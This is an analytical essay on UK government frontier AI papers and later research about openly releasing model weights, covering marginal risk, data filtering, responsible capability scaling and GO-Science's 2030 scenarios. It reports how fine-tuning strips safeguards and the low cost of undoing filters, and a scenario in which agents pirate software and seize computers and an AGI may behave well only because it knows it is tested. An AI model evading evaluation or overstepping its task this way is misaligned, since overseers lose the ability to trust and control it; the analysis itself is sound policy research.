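marginal risk = *R*(with open release) − *R*(baseline).

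The objection is that DSIT's three premises about lost control can all be true without open release adding much danger. Suppose a model can explain how a disease spreads, but only as well as an encyclopedia does. Publishing the model is irreversible, users can alter it and nobody can monitor them, but the release adds almost nothing to the risk.

How risky a release looks depends on the baseline. It may look risky compared with web search, much less risky compared with an API that people can easily trick, and harmless compared with an almost identical open model from the month before. The last comparison can mislead, because ten successive releases could each add very little risk but add a great deal together.

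DSIT had already conceded part of the point. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, DSIT wrote that whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search "remains unclear", because studies did not yet control for this. Without that comparison, an experiment in which a model gives someone dangerous information cannot show that the model made a difference. Arvind Narayanan, who had commented on DSIT's draft, later co-authored Kapoor and colleagues' paper.

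That paper divides risk assessment into six steps. Analysts should specify the threat and who would carry it out, then describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. Next, they should look for evidence that open models add to the risk and ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, they should state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to bioweapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily wrong, but could not establish an increased risk by itself.

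They also assessed two cases, and judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. For sexual images of people made without their consent, they found the marginal risk considerable. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, after which non-experts can use it on a laptop or phone, and such images had already harmed real people. Marginal risk is therefore not always an argument for release, though people sometimes use it as one.

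On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 that made the comparison DSIT had found missing. Neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. These results apply to the models of that time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Anthropic had tightened protections around its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain or make such weapons. Anthropic did not find that the model does help, but its assessment was still very different from the 2024 results.

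Seger and colleagues had taken a more cautious position in 2023. They accepted that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits, and that existing models arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they argued that some of the highly capable models likely to appear in the near future "should not be open-sourced, at least not initially", though these might become safe to release later as society grew more resilient and safety techniques improved. They recommended that risk assessments consider what a model could do after fine-tuning, and that other kinds of access, such as staged release, be used to secure some of the benefits of open-sourcing. They also said governments should step in where the stakes were high enough.

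Supporters of openness often reply that publishing software makes it safer because more people find and fix its bugs. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for highly capable models. Releasing one lets attackers disable its safeguards and learn more about its weaknesses. Finding those weaknesses is slow and expensive for defenders, fixing them is seldom straightforward, and fixes that work may not reach the many products built on the model.

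Both papers treat release as irreversible and want better risk assessment, which makes them closer than the usual division into open and closed camps suggests. They disagree mainly about what to do before good evidence exists. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to show that open models add to a risk before treating them as its cause. Seger and colleagues thought that some harms could be so severe that waiting for proof would be a mistake. A developer that offers an API can learn from early misuse and change course, but proof that an open model is dangerous may only arrive after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

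The evidence-based approach seems better for most models, since almost any useful technology would fail if the only test were whether someone could misuse it. The approach is less convincing for a model that might contribute to mass casualties. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not cover unknown kinds of risk. The framework also does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks, so it cannot determine on its own whether a model should be released.

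In their verdict on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption looks less safe now that GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox in tests. The tests do not refute the verdict, because the people running them were researchers rather than criminals and exploiting a known flaw is a different task from finding a new one, but they are a reason to assess the risk again. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who were leading authors on the two papers, have since co-written the 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, which credits open models with enabling research and treats tampering and uncontrolled spread as the defining difficulties in managing their risks.

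### Safeguards that survive modification

If a developer could build safeguards that fine-tuning did not remove, the second premise would weaken and permanence would matter less. In a 2025 post on managing open-weight risks, AISI researchers rated the available options. They offered the ratings as best guesses and thought that no option could give hard guarantees. They considered it especially important to audit a model with full access before release, including by fine-tuning it to see how dangerous it could become, and to curate the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

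O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A keyword search first passed any document with fewer than two listed terms, which cleared over 90% of them. A small text classifier then screened the rest and rejected those it classified as risky. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data, including harmless biology.

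The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on questions with four options. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a harder format, where a model has to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no measurable loss.

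The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is real progress in answering DSIT's premise, because filtering makes restoring a dangerous capability much harder than removing a refusal.

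Filtering also has clear limits. A filtered model could use the relevant information well when the researchers supplied it. They note that a person who can find such information could also use it without a model, which is the marginal-risk argument again. Adding a second technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics helped, but no defence they tested withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small and much less capable than commercial ones, and multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack.

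Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter in 10,000 steps costs less than $100 in computing, provided that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can keep knowledge of a whole scientific field out of a model but does little against general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Cyber skills are an open problem because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge, and a model without knowledge of software flaws would be little use to the people who fix them.

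Biological design tools, which DSIT raised in 2023, are another difficult case. These specialised models help scientists design proteins and other biological material. They fell outside the summit's definition of frontier AI, but DSIT noted that general models could operate them and make them easier to use. It added that developers often open-source such tools, "which makes implementing safeguards challenging".

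Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, tested filtering by training a family of protein models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models became noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with almost no change on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest. They called the safeguard moderately effective but not durable.

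Researchers are now trying to make the missing knowledge harder to put back. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted subject during initial training, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. At a billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. That is a large gain, but a twentyfold increase would raise a $100 computing cost to only $2,000. This sum is purely illustrative, because the $100 and the twentyfold increase come from different models and subjects, but it suggests that computing costs alone will not stop a serious attacker.

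Data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues relied on a harmless set of documents and questions that had cost its creators more than $200,000, and they expected dangerous material to take more expertise to assemble. They published their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed.

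## Access to models in the risk assessments: misuse, scrutiny and concentrated power

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (Annex A) treated openness as part of a wider question about who would build, control and have access to AI. This question was one of five "critical uncertainties" that GO-Science thought would shape the risks up to 2030, along with capability, safety, levels of use and geopolitics. GO-Science considered both the control that developers give up when they publish a model's weights and the power they gain over people who depend on the model if they keep the weights private.

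GO-Science divided the question of access into six parts. One covered both the availability of open models and the ability of smaller developers to find new solutions. The others were computing power and data, skills, business models, regulation, and links to other technologies such as quantum computing. GO-Science thought computing power and data mattered most. The experts it consulted did not expect either to hold back the next generation of models, although one estimate was that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026.

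These other factors also affect how many open models there are, since a developer has to train a model before publishing it. GO-Science's full scenarios report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), warned that copyright rulings might mean only the largest companies could afford good training data, which would hold back open-source developers. A court ruling could therefore reduce the supply of open models even if the case did not concern the publication of weights.

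### Misuse and outside scrutiny

In two paragraphs of Annex A, GO-Science compared a market with many open models to one with a few closed models, and called the challenge from open models "qualitatively different". It said that giving many developers or users access to a model makes malicious use more likely and "dramatically increases" the number of people and organisations a regulator may have to deal with. But it also said that a larger community can look for biases and faults, and that users can adapt a model to their own needs.

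GO-Science worded its point about misuse too broadly, because a popular closed service also gives many people access. A chart in Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, shows that ChatGPT, a closed service, reached 100 million monthly users in two months. The developer of an open model, unlike that of a closed one, cannot monitor the model's users or cut them off.

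The argument about regulation is stronger. If a closed model has a dangerous fault, a regulator can deal with one company, which can then correct the model for every customer. With an open model, the regulator may also need to reach the people who modified it, the companies that host it and individual users, some of them abroad. GO-Science later concluded that laws might have to cover "any potential developer or user" of a highly capable open system. Such laws would also burden the academics and small firms that make good use of open models.

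Annex A also supports the argument for outside scrutiny. It describes closed models as "intrinsically less transparent" and notes that the most extensive evaluations tended to come from the developers, with little peer review. GO-Science also noted the commercial interests of many experts who predicted the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. Independent researchers generally could not inspect the models behind these claims.

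Publishing weights would give researchers models to test, but not necessarily the computing power to test them, which GO-Science thought an average academic group lacked. The people checking the largest models are therefore likely to work at companies and well-funded laboratories, a smaller group than the phrase "a larger developer community" implies.

### The dangers of a few closed models

GO-Science accepted that a market with a few closed models might offer fewer opportunities for misuse, but it was concerned that one model's faults could spread to everything built on it. Its example was prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. If hundreds of products use the same model, an attack that works on one may work on many of the others. Bias can spread in the same way. Employers that appear to decide independently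 could all reject the same applicants because they sort applications with the same model.

Dependence on a few models is worrying whether or not their weights are public. If most products used one open model, they would also share its faults, and the developer would have no way to correct those faults in every product. Open release reduces this risk only if it leads to products using different models. GO-Science thought it could make the market more diverse, but added that open-source projects were "often dependent on big tech corporations".

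GO-Science also saw risks in unequal access and market concentration, particularly if large firms kept buying start-ups. According to the full report, five technology companies bought 76 AI start-ups between 2010 and 2021, and Apple and Google made 60% of those purchases. The report also says large firms earned 71% of UK AI revenue although they made up only 4% of the country's AI firms. These figures are evidence of concentration, but they cover the whole AI industry and don't show whether keeping model weights private causes it.

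In the UK government's discussion paper, DSIT explained how market power might become concentrated and reproduced a diagram from the Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 review of foundation models. A frontier model costs a great deal to train before it earns anything, which favours companies that can spread the cost over many customers. Established leaders also have better access to specialist staff and advanced computers. Their lead may grow because they can train on data from their users or use their own AI to speed up research.

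DSIT warned that the result could be less innovation and less consumer choice. People with few alternatives would have less say over how companies used their personal data, which DSIT linked to manipulation, surveillance and the erosion of democratic norms.

DSIT did not discuss open release as a possible remedy for market power. Publishing weights would help a firm that wanted to build a product without paying to train a model, but would do much less for one that wanted to train a model to compete with the leading developers. Just before the passage on market power, DSIT also warned that intense competition could lead developers to spend too little on safety. Open release could therefore give consumers more choice while putting developers under more pressure to neglect safety, and DSIT did not say how it would balance the two.

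### Influence over regulation and who was consulted

GO-Science added that concentration might be more dangerous if the makers of a few closed models had "disproportionate influence over their regulation". A company can know more about its model than any official, but it can also have a commercial reason to favour rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

The acknowledgements in the UK government's Annex A name seven people from Google DeepMind (including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis), two from Microsoft, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, the language model developer Cohere, and Stability AI, which had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. No one is listed as working for Meta or Hugging Face.

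The list does not show whether GO-Science approached Meta or Hugging Face. It also includes many academics, whose views on openness cannot be inferred from their employers. DSIT's review panel included Irene Solaiman, who worked on policy at Hugging Face. Even so, the large closed laboratories were much better represented in Annex A than the companies that published weights. This imbalance probably matters more for the experts' forecast that open models would stay behind than for the comparison of open and closed markets, in which GO-Science warned about the influence of companies like those it had consulted.

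### Annex B's security view

The UK government's security assessment gives more weight to the dangers of open models. It describes open-source generative AI as "facilitating rapid proliferation and increasing democratisation" by making models easier to develop. Wider access has implications for global safety and security, especially where a model lacks effective safeguards.

The condition about safeguards makes the claim more reasonable, since a weak model or one with no dangerous abilities may add little risk however many people have it. But the condition is less reassuring than it seems, because users can remove many safeguards from an open model after its release.

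Officials gave probabilities for whether open models would improve or overtake closed ones, but none for the harm that their spread might cause. They also did not separate that harm from the effects of generative AI in general. They expected AI tools to help less sophisticated attackers do things that had been beyond them, but that forecast covered closed services too. They thought that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains for materials and equipment would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025.

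Annex B discusses concentration as a problem of dependence. Organisations that build generative AI into critical functions may come to rely on opaque supply chains "controlled by a small number of firms". Officials also thought it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private companies' progress. Although Annex B does not make the connection, open models might ease both problems, because organisations could run them without relying on the developer and officials could examine them directly.

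The three papers do not contradict one another on the facts. GO-Science gave the fullest account, because it set out the drawbacks of open and closed models together. Annex B, a threat assessment, concentrated on what attackers might gain and gave hardly any reason to let a developer publish its weights. DSIT recognised the value of open release for innovation and research, but discussed market power separately, without mentioning that open release had any bearing on it.

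### Five versions of 2030

In the full report, GO-Science scored each of its five scenarios for 2030 from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high access score means open access, and a high safety score means safety measures are reliable and keep pace with the technology.

| Scenario | Who has access | What goes wrong | Part open models play | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Anyone with the skills to use it | Cyberattacks, accidents and bioweapon plots | They lead the field and cause the main danger | 5 | 1 |
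| AI disrupts the workforce | Customers of large technology firms | Job losses, inequality and a public backlash | Very little; small developers cannot afford to compete | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | Users of many competing suppliers | Fraud, identity theft, disinformation and espionage | One source of tools among several | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Paying customers | Evaluators cannot be sure the leading system is safe | They are far behind | 1 | 4 |
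| AI disappoints | Mainly customers of large laboratories | Errors, biased decisions and some misuse | They begin to catch up as progress slows | 1 | 4 |

**Unpredictable advanced AI**, a GO-Science scenario, begins when international conflict disrupts the supply of chips and only the large laboratories can afford what is left. Open-source researchers respond by working on systems that need less computing power. Several prominent developers, worried about a few companies holding too much power, leave the large laboratories to join them. Concentration in the closed market therefore helps to bring about the open-source breakthrough in this scenario.

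In the late 2020s the open-source developers combine several narrow AI systems with ordinary software to make autonomous agents. An agent given a task works out a plan, sets itself smaller goals and learns to use new tools. It pursues the task with little regard for side effects, and some agents pirate software or take over other people's data and computers. The developers release these systems with little safety infrastructure. The large laboratories catch up within a few weeks, but by then the early users have had a large effect.

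Some of that effect is good. Academics use the agents to develop vaccines and new energy storage materials, while other developers find and fix bugs. But attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and severe, and cyber incidents lead to conflicts between groups of countries. By 2030 intelligence services are discovering terrorist groups that want to use the tools to make biological weapons. The October 2023 version describes these groups as "trying to develop" weapons, but in the full report they are developing them, and it seems only a matter of time before a plot succeeds.

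The agents' makers combine narrow models instead of training a giant new one. None of these models would meet the summit's definition of frontier AI by itself, so a rule against publishing frontier weights might miss them, and the finished agents would catch regulators by surprise. GO-Science suggested that policymakers consider ways to track, control or shut down open models after release. It did not explain how anyone could do the hardest part, which is shutting down copies on private machines.

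The **AI "Wild West"** scenario has less capable models and many more suppliers. Large laboratories compete with start-ups and open-source developers, and some of the most advanced systems come from authoritarian states. In 2025, criminals begin to find phishing and identity-theft add-ons for open language models on the dark web. New online platforms are slow to moderate what people post. By 2030, voice cloning and convincing fake text are easy to produce, many people have fallen victim to organised crime, and the authorities cannot keep up.

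Open models make this crime wave easier but are not its only cause. The main AI companies have fairly good safety systems, and the difficulty is the number and variety of tools in circulation. GO-Science also pointed out the benefits of a diverse market, including new businesses and products that suit different people. It wanted policymakers to consider the loss of these benefits in any regulation that made it harder for new developers to compete with established ones.

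The scenario's concern about foreign espionage applies more directly to services hosted abroad than to open weights, which a company can run on its own computers. A downloaded model could still have hidden flaws, but the company has more control over where its data goes.

In **Advanced AI on a knife edge**, the most dangerous system belongs to a large company, which launches it as a service and calls it AGI. The evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, set its own goals along the way and control robots. Most people can afford to use it, but the company has not published its weights, and open-source developers are far from matching it.

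In this scenario, the system has passed the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving well only because it knows they are testing it. It may be able to improve its own code. Hackers are trying to steal it, and if they succeeded, a very powerful model could be used without controls. GO-Science thought this scenario had the greatest potential benefits and "the most potential to end with a catastrophic outcome". Some of the experts it consulted thought such outcomes were implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario was worth planning for.

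This scenario also weakens an argument for API access, which is that the company can in principle withdraw or correct its system, while the developer of an open model cannot. In the scenario, businesses and households have come to depend on the system, so switching it off would do serious damage. GO-Science concluded that governments should make developers design ways to recall and contain such systems well before anyone needs them.

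### What the scenarios can show

GO-Science left any UK government response out of its scenarios. It also excluded largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. The scenarios therefore illustrate possible harms from open release but do not show how likely they are. They also cannot show that a closed market would be safer, because the closed scenarios excluded largely benign outcomes too.

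Of GO-Science's five scenarios, the two with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and the other three score 4 or 5. This pattern reflects how GO-Science chose the scenarios, so it isn't independent evidence that open access and low safety go together. Experts at its workshops judged that open access fit best with less safe systems, partly because authorities would find it harder to monitor use. GO-Science used judgements of this kind to decide which combinations to discard. As a result, none of the five scenarios shows what a world with both open access and good safety would be like.

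The safety score does not measure total danger either. "Advanced AI on a knife edge" scores 4 because its developers have worked hard on safety, even though GO-Science thought it was the scenario most likely to end in catastrophe. "Unpredictable advanced AI" was unusual because it combined high capability with open access, whereas the experts had associated high capability with controlled access.

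Another problem is that GO-Science's access scale combines the publication of weights with the size of the developer and the cost of the model. At the controlled end, large technology firms own expensive models and offer them through APIs. At the open end are start-ups and open-source developers, whose models need less money and computing power and can run locally. Meta did not fit at either end in 2023, since it was a very large company that published the weights of expensive models. Harm in an "open" scenario might come from public weights, cheap training or the large number of suppliers, and the score does not show which.

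The scenarios are more useful for finding weaknesses in a policy. A UK ban on publishing frontier weights, for example, would do nothing about the private system in "Advanced AI on a knife edge" or the job losses in "AI disrupts the workforce". In the "Wild West" scenario it would not bind suppliers abroad, and in "Unpredictable advanced AI" it would work only if regulators recognised the new agents before their release. A ban might still be justified, but it would leave the government exposed to risks in most of the futures GO-Science described.

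GO-Science also commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public. Participants put safety first, and in the "Unpredictable advanced AI" scenario their concerns about mistakes and misuse outweighed the medical benefits. One participant wanted something safer and "maybe not something everyone can access". The organisers had told participants that the scenarios focused on risks, and GO-Science acknowledged that this probably influenced the responses. The workshops are weak evidence of what the public thinks about open models in general, because they had so few participants and included no benign future to consider.

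None of the 2023 papers puts a figure on the benefits or harms of open release. GO-Science's scenario scores summarise its stories, and it based its estimates of how widely people would use AI on the same stories. A proper comparison would estimate how much misuse and competition open models add and how many faults outsiders find in them, then weigh these against the harms of a closed market. In its full report, GO-Science left policymakers to decide whether the benefits of open models were worth the risks of letting anyone adapt a powerful system.

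## Open-sourcing as an irreversible step in the guidance to companies

In its guidance of 27 October, DSIT left developers to decide, model by model, whether open release was worth the risk. It offered them a procedure called responsible capability scaling, and gave open-sourcing as its only example of an irreversible deployment. It did not advise developers on when to keep a model's weights private.

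### How responsible capability scaling works

A developer that follows this procedure decides how much risk it will accept before it knows how dangerous its next model will be. That makes the decision harder to fudge, because the developer hasn't yet seen what the model could earn. As the UK government set it out, the core of the procedure has five steps:

1. Assess the risk before training a model, again before deploying it, and at intervals afterwards. The assessment should cover severe harms even if they are unlikely, and also the model's benefits.
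2. Fix risk thresholds in advance. A threshold might be a significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks. The developer turns it into tests specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether the model has reached it.
3. Commit to safety measures for each threshold, and go on to the next stage of development or deployment only when they are in place.
4. Reassess the risk that remains, and add more measures if it is still too high. DSIT's example of a standard was risk "as low as reasonably practicable".
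5. Prepare to pause. If a model reaches a threshold before the promised measures are ready, the developer stops training it or reduces customers' access to it. Customers should know beforehand that this could happen.

DSIT also asked developers to adapt their measures to each stage of deployment, share their assessments with governments and other companies, and make named people accountable for key decisions.

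DSIT thought nobody was likely to be able to define tests that reliably caught every known risk, and it suggested setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin for error. If the margin proves too small, a developer can tighten access to a model offered through an API, but not to one whose weights it has published. Publishing weights therefore presumably requires a wider margin, although DSIT did not draw that conclusion.

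### Where open-sourcing enters

Open-sourcing first appears in the guidance as an ordinary choice. DSIT listed several decisions that deserve more care as models improve, including what data to train on, whether to deploy a model through an API or open-source it, and what advice to give users.

DSIT treats open-sourcing as a special case in its list of stages at which a developer might need new measures. The stages are further training, small-scale use inside the company, public release through an API, giving the model extra powers such as internet access, and finally "irreversible deployment", with open-sourcing as the example. DSIT says that some models may be dangerous even to possess, because someone might steal them, while others pose a significant risk only after large-scale or irreversible deployment. A model can therefore be safe enough to offer through an API but too dangerous to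 open-source.

DSIT then advised developers to deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that they can notice harm while they can still limit it. Scale and reversibility are separate, since a developer can switch off a public API that reaches millions of people, while weights sent to only a dozen laboratories could leak from any of them. Open release is both large and irreversible, so under this advice it comes last.

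### The paragraph on open-sourcing

The guidance has one paragraph on open-sourcing, which opens "Consider the potential risks of open-sourcing models". DSIT asks developers to acknowledge that some models may pose additional risks if open-sourced, even after attempts to make them safe. It repeats its reasons from the discussion paper, that release is permanent and users may alter the model.

The request uses the weak verbs "consider" and "acknowledge", while elsewhere in the same chapter DSIT told developers to define thresholds, commit to measures and inform governments. A company could meet the request by discussing the risks and then publishing the weights as planned.

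DSIT conceded at the end of the paragraph that open-source systems have "significant benefits" for researchers, including those working on AI safety, and that these may outweigh the risks in some cases. It gave no example of such a case. Although GO-Science had just discussed how a few closed models might concentrate power, DSIT also left out benefits unrelated to research, such as cheaper products and more competition, so a developer that weighed only what the paragraph mentions would undervalue openness.

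The paragraph also does not set a threshold above which weights should stay private, or name anyone to decide whether the benefits are large enough. Readers can fill some of these gaps from the rest of the chapter. If open-sourcing is a separate stage of deployment, and each stage may need its own measures, then a developer ought to assess open release separately and make a named person answerable for the result. This reading is sensible, but DSIT left companies to infer it.

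DSIT also put the paragraph in an odd place, under preparations to pause, where the main advice is to be ready to stop training or reduce access. After an open release, a developer can pause work on its next model but can no longer reduce access to the released one. The placement makes sense as a warning that pausing will not work after release, so the developer must think the decision through beforehand.

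Before publishing the guidance, DSIT showed it to the companies that were publishing safety policies, including Meta. That might explain the mild wording, but there is no evidence that any company asked for it. DSIT had also said that it was not recommending any particular combination of measures, which would be enough to explain the wording.

### Why outside evaluators need to alter the model

The advice on testing is much firmer, and more useful to anyone deciding whether to publish weights. DSIT wanted independent evaluators to examine models, especially before deployment, because their findings can inform irreversible decisions. It asked developers to let evaluators fine-tune models securely and to give them versions without safeguards.

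These requests answer different questions. A version without safeguards shows what the model can already do when it stops refusing, and fine-tuning shows what someone else could teach it. Let *s* be a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability with its safeguards working, *u* its score without them, and *f* the best score that anyone could reach by fine-tuning it. Normally

*s* ≤ *u* ≤ *f*.

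With an API that does not allow fine-tuning, the danger is between *s* and *u*, depending on how well the safeguards resist attempts to get round them. With an open release it is *f*, at least in the hands of users with the skill and money to fine-tune the model. A test with the safeguards on measures only *s*, which matters least of the three for an open release.

Evaluators can only establish a lower bound on *f*, which is the best score they get after trying some methods for a few weeks. After publication, other people may find better methods or better data, and they have no time limit. This is another reason for a wide safety margin, and for DSIT's request that developers give evaluators sufficient time.

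An evaluator who downloads a model to test it may leak it or have it stolen. DSIT therefore suggested that, unless security is good enough, evaluators work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's machines, and that developers check evaluators' identities or watermark their copies. These precautions are useful even when the developer plans to publish the model, because the tests may show that it should not be published, and a leak would already have made it public.

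DSIT also noted that open models give more opportunities for independent evaluation because a broader community can take part. Most of that evaluation happens too late to affect the decision about whether to release the model, though it can improve the next one.

### The nine processes when the weights are public

The guidance contains nine processes, with 42 practices between them. DSIT mostly wrote them for a developer that keeps control of its model. The table shows what still applies to a developer that publishes the weights.

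| Process | Can the developer carry it out? | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Only before release | The developer can set thresholds and decline to publish, but cannot reduce access later |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Fully | Outsiders can test the weights as well, but only earlier results can affect the decision to release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Fully, except about use | The developer can describe the model and its tests but sees little of what people do with it |
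| Security controls, including securing weights | Only before release | Guarding the weights has no purpose once anyone can download them |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Fully | The developer can take reports, but its fixes reach only users who install them |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Hardly at all | Users can avoid many watermarks, and the developer cannot record what their copies produce |
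| Research on risks posed by AI | Fully | Outside researchers gain direct access to the model |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Hardly at all | Filters, account bans and withdrawal all depend on the developer running the model |
| Data input controls and audits | Only before release | The developer can filter its own training data but not the data others use for fine-tuning |

Developers who open-source a model lose the most in misuse prevention. DSIT stated that its chapter on preventing misuse was about models behind APIs, and that many of the methods in it were unavailable to developers of open-source models. DSIT recommended filters on requests and answers, limits on suspicious users, identity checks, and rehearsals for withdrawing a model quickly. A developer that publishes weights can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for public reports of misuse and try to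 enforce its licence.

In the background to that chapter, DSIT wrote that open-source access to "low-risk models" might improve understanding of AI safety, and contrasted this with methods for preventing the misuse of "higher-risk models". The contrast suggests publishing low-risk models and keeping higher-risk ones behind an API. This is the closest the guidance comes to a rule on open release, but DSIT did not define low risk and made the point in passing, in a chapter about closed models.

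Securing a model's weights before release preserves the developer's choice of whether to release them. Security can also matter afterwards, because a developer that publishes a model with safeguards may still hold an earlier version that never had them, or a version it trained to comply with every request for testing.

Once a model is openly released, identifiers of AI-generated content are nearly as hard to keep in place as misuse controls. DSIT described a method that makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain phrases, so that a detector can recognise a long enough passage. If the developer's software adds this pattern as the model writes, people who run their own copy can leave that software out. DSIT warned that even with a closed model, someone might erase the pattern by having another AI system paraphrase the text. It also suggested a searchable database of a model's outputs,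 which the developer cannot compile when other people run the model on their own computers.

Data controls last better than other safeguards after a model is released, because developers apply them before training and their effect stays in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues later found this with material on biological threats. DSIT was still cautious about data controls, noting that a model may infer information its developers have removed. It also wanted companies to audit the data that customers use for fine-tuning, but a developer cannot do this for people who have downloaded the model.

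A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must therefore finish almost all of its safety work before release, whereas one that offers the model through an API can spread the work over the model's life. DSIT recommended rapid fixes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, but these are of little use to a developer that has published the weights.

### One model, two kinds of deployment

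Suppose a company tests its new model on 100 tasks involved in breaking into computer networks. The company has decided in advance not to deploy any model that can complete more than 20 of them for a user. These figures are invented.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Against a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, plain requests | 5 | Passes |
| Safeguards on, experts trying to get round them | 15 | Passes |
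| Safeguards removed | 45 | Fails |
| Fine-tuned on examples of attacks | 60 | Fails |

For the API, the relevant score is 15, because customers cannot remove the safeguards but some will try to evade them. The company starts with a few hundred vetted customers and then opens the service to everyone. In the fourth month a new trick spreads online and raises the score to 30, which is above the threshold. The procedure works as planned. The company restricts the affected requests, improves its filter, tests again, gets a score of 12 and resumes service.

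In the ninth month the company considers publishing the weights. Its record looks good, with one incident that it fixed quickly. But it can't rely on the filter or the refusals after an open release. The relevant scores are now 45 and 60, and the model fails the test it passed for the API.

The nine months of service did little to answer this question. The company learned what customers try to do and which tricks they use, but every customer used the model with its safeguards on. The company could have learned the other two scores before launch from evaluators with the access DSIT recommended. Starting with a reversible deployment is good advice for finding unexpected problems, but an uneventful period on an API is poor evidence that open release is safe.

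The company could keep the model behind its API or give a few researchers closer access. It could train another version without the dangerous material, though this is hard for cyber skills. It could also argue that publishing the model may add little marginal risk if a rival's open model already completes 45 of the tasks.

DSIT's paragraph also allows the company to open-source the model if it decides that the benefits to researchers outweigh the risk. Another company could follow the same guidance just as carefully and keep an identical model private.

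### What the companies answered

In September 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked the leading companies to describe their policies in the nine areas. The UK government's press release names six that replied, and the government's page of replies also lists Inflection, an American start-up.

Meta had the most reason to address open release. In its reply, Meta (2023) said that it had released more than a thousand models and frameworks in the previous decade, and that thousands of outside contributors helped it find and reduce risks more quickly. It also argued that openness lets academics, charities and others help decide how models should behave. Its main example was Llama 2, which it had submitted to a public hacking event in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tested it and other companies' models. Meta had also published a research paper, a developer guide and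 a list of prohibited uses for Llama 2.

In one sentence, Meta partly agreed with the government: "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". It did not explain how it would decide which ones were inappropriate.

This defence of openness appears under the heading on reporting vulnerabilities after release, where it fits well because outside scrutiny is an open model's clearest advantage. Under the next heading, on monitoring misuse after deployment, Meta's entire answer was "See response above." Yet a way for people to report faults does not amount to monitoring for misuse. Meta did provide addresses for reporting bad outputs and licence breaches, but these rely on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to report it.

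On responsible capability scaling, Meta referred to its general record and the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July, but gave no thresholds. Its promise to protect weights covered only "unreleased" ones, and no such promise could cover weights already released. Meta also reported testing whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and said that the findings were marginal and that it had mitigated them. The claim that the findings were marginal is reassuring about Llama 2, but the claim of mitigation is less so, because users could undo the mitigation if it consisted of training the model to refuse.

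The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed the government's requests and the companies' replies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It thought most of the requests were fine but found independent risk assessment "glaringly missing". MIRI judged that none of the companies' policies was close to adequate, though some were considerably better than others. It also rejected the premise of responsible scaling, on the grounds that nobody was scaling frontier AI responsibly at the time.

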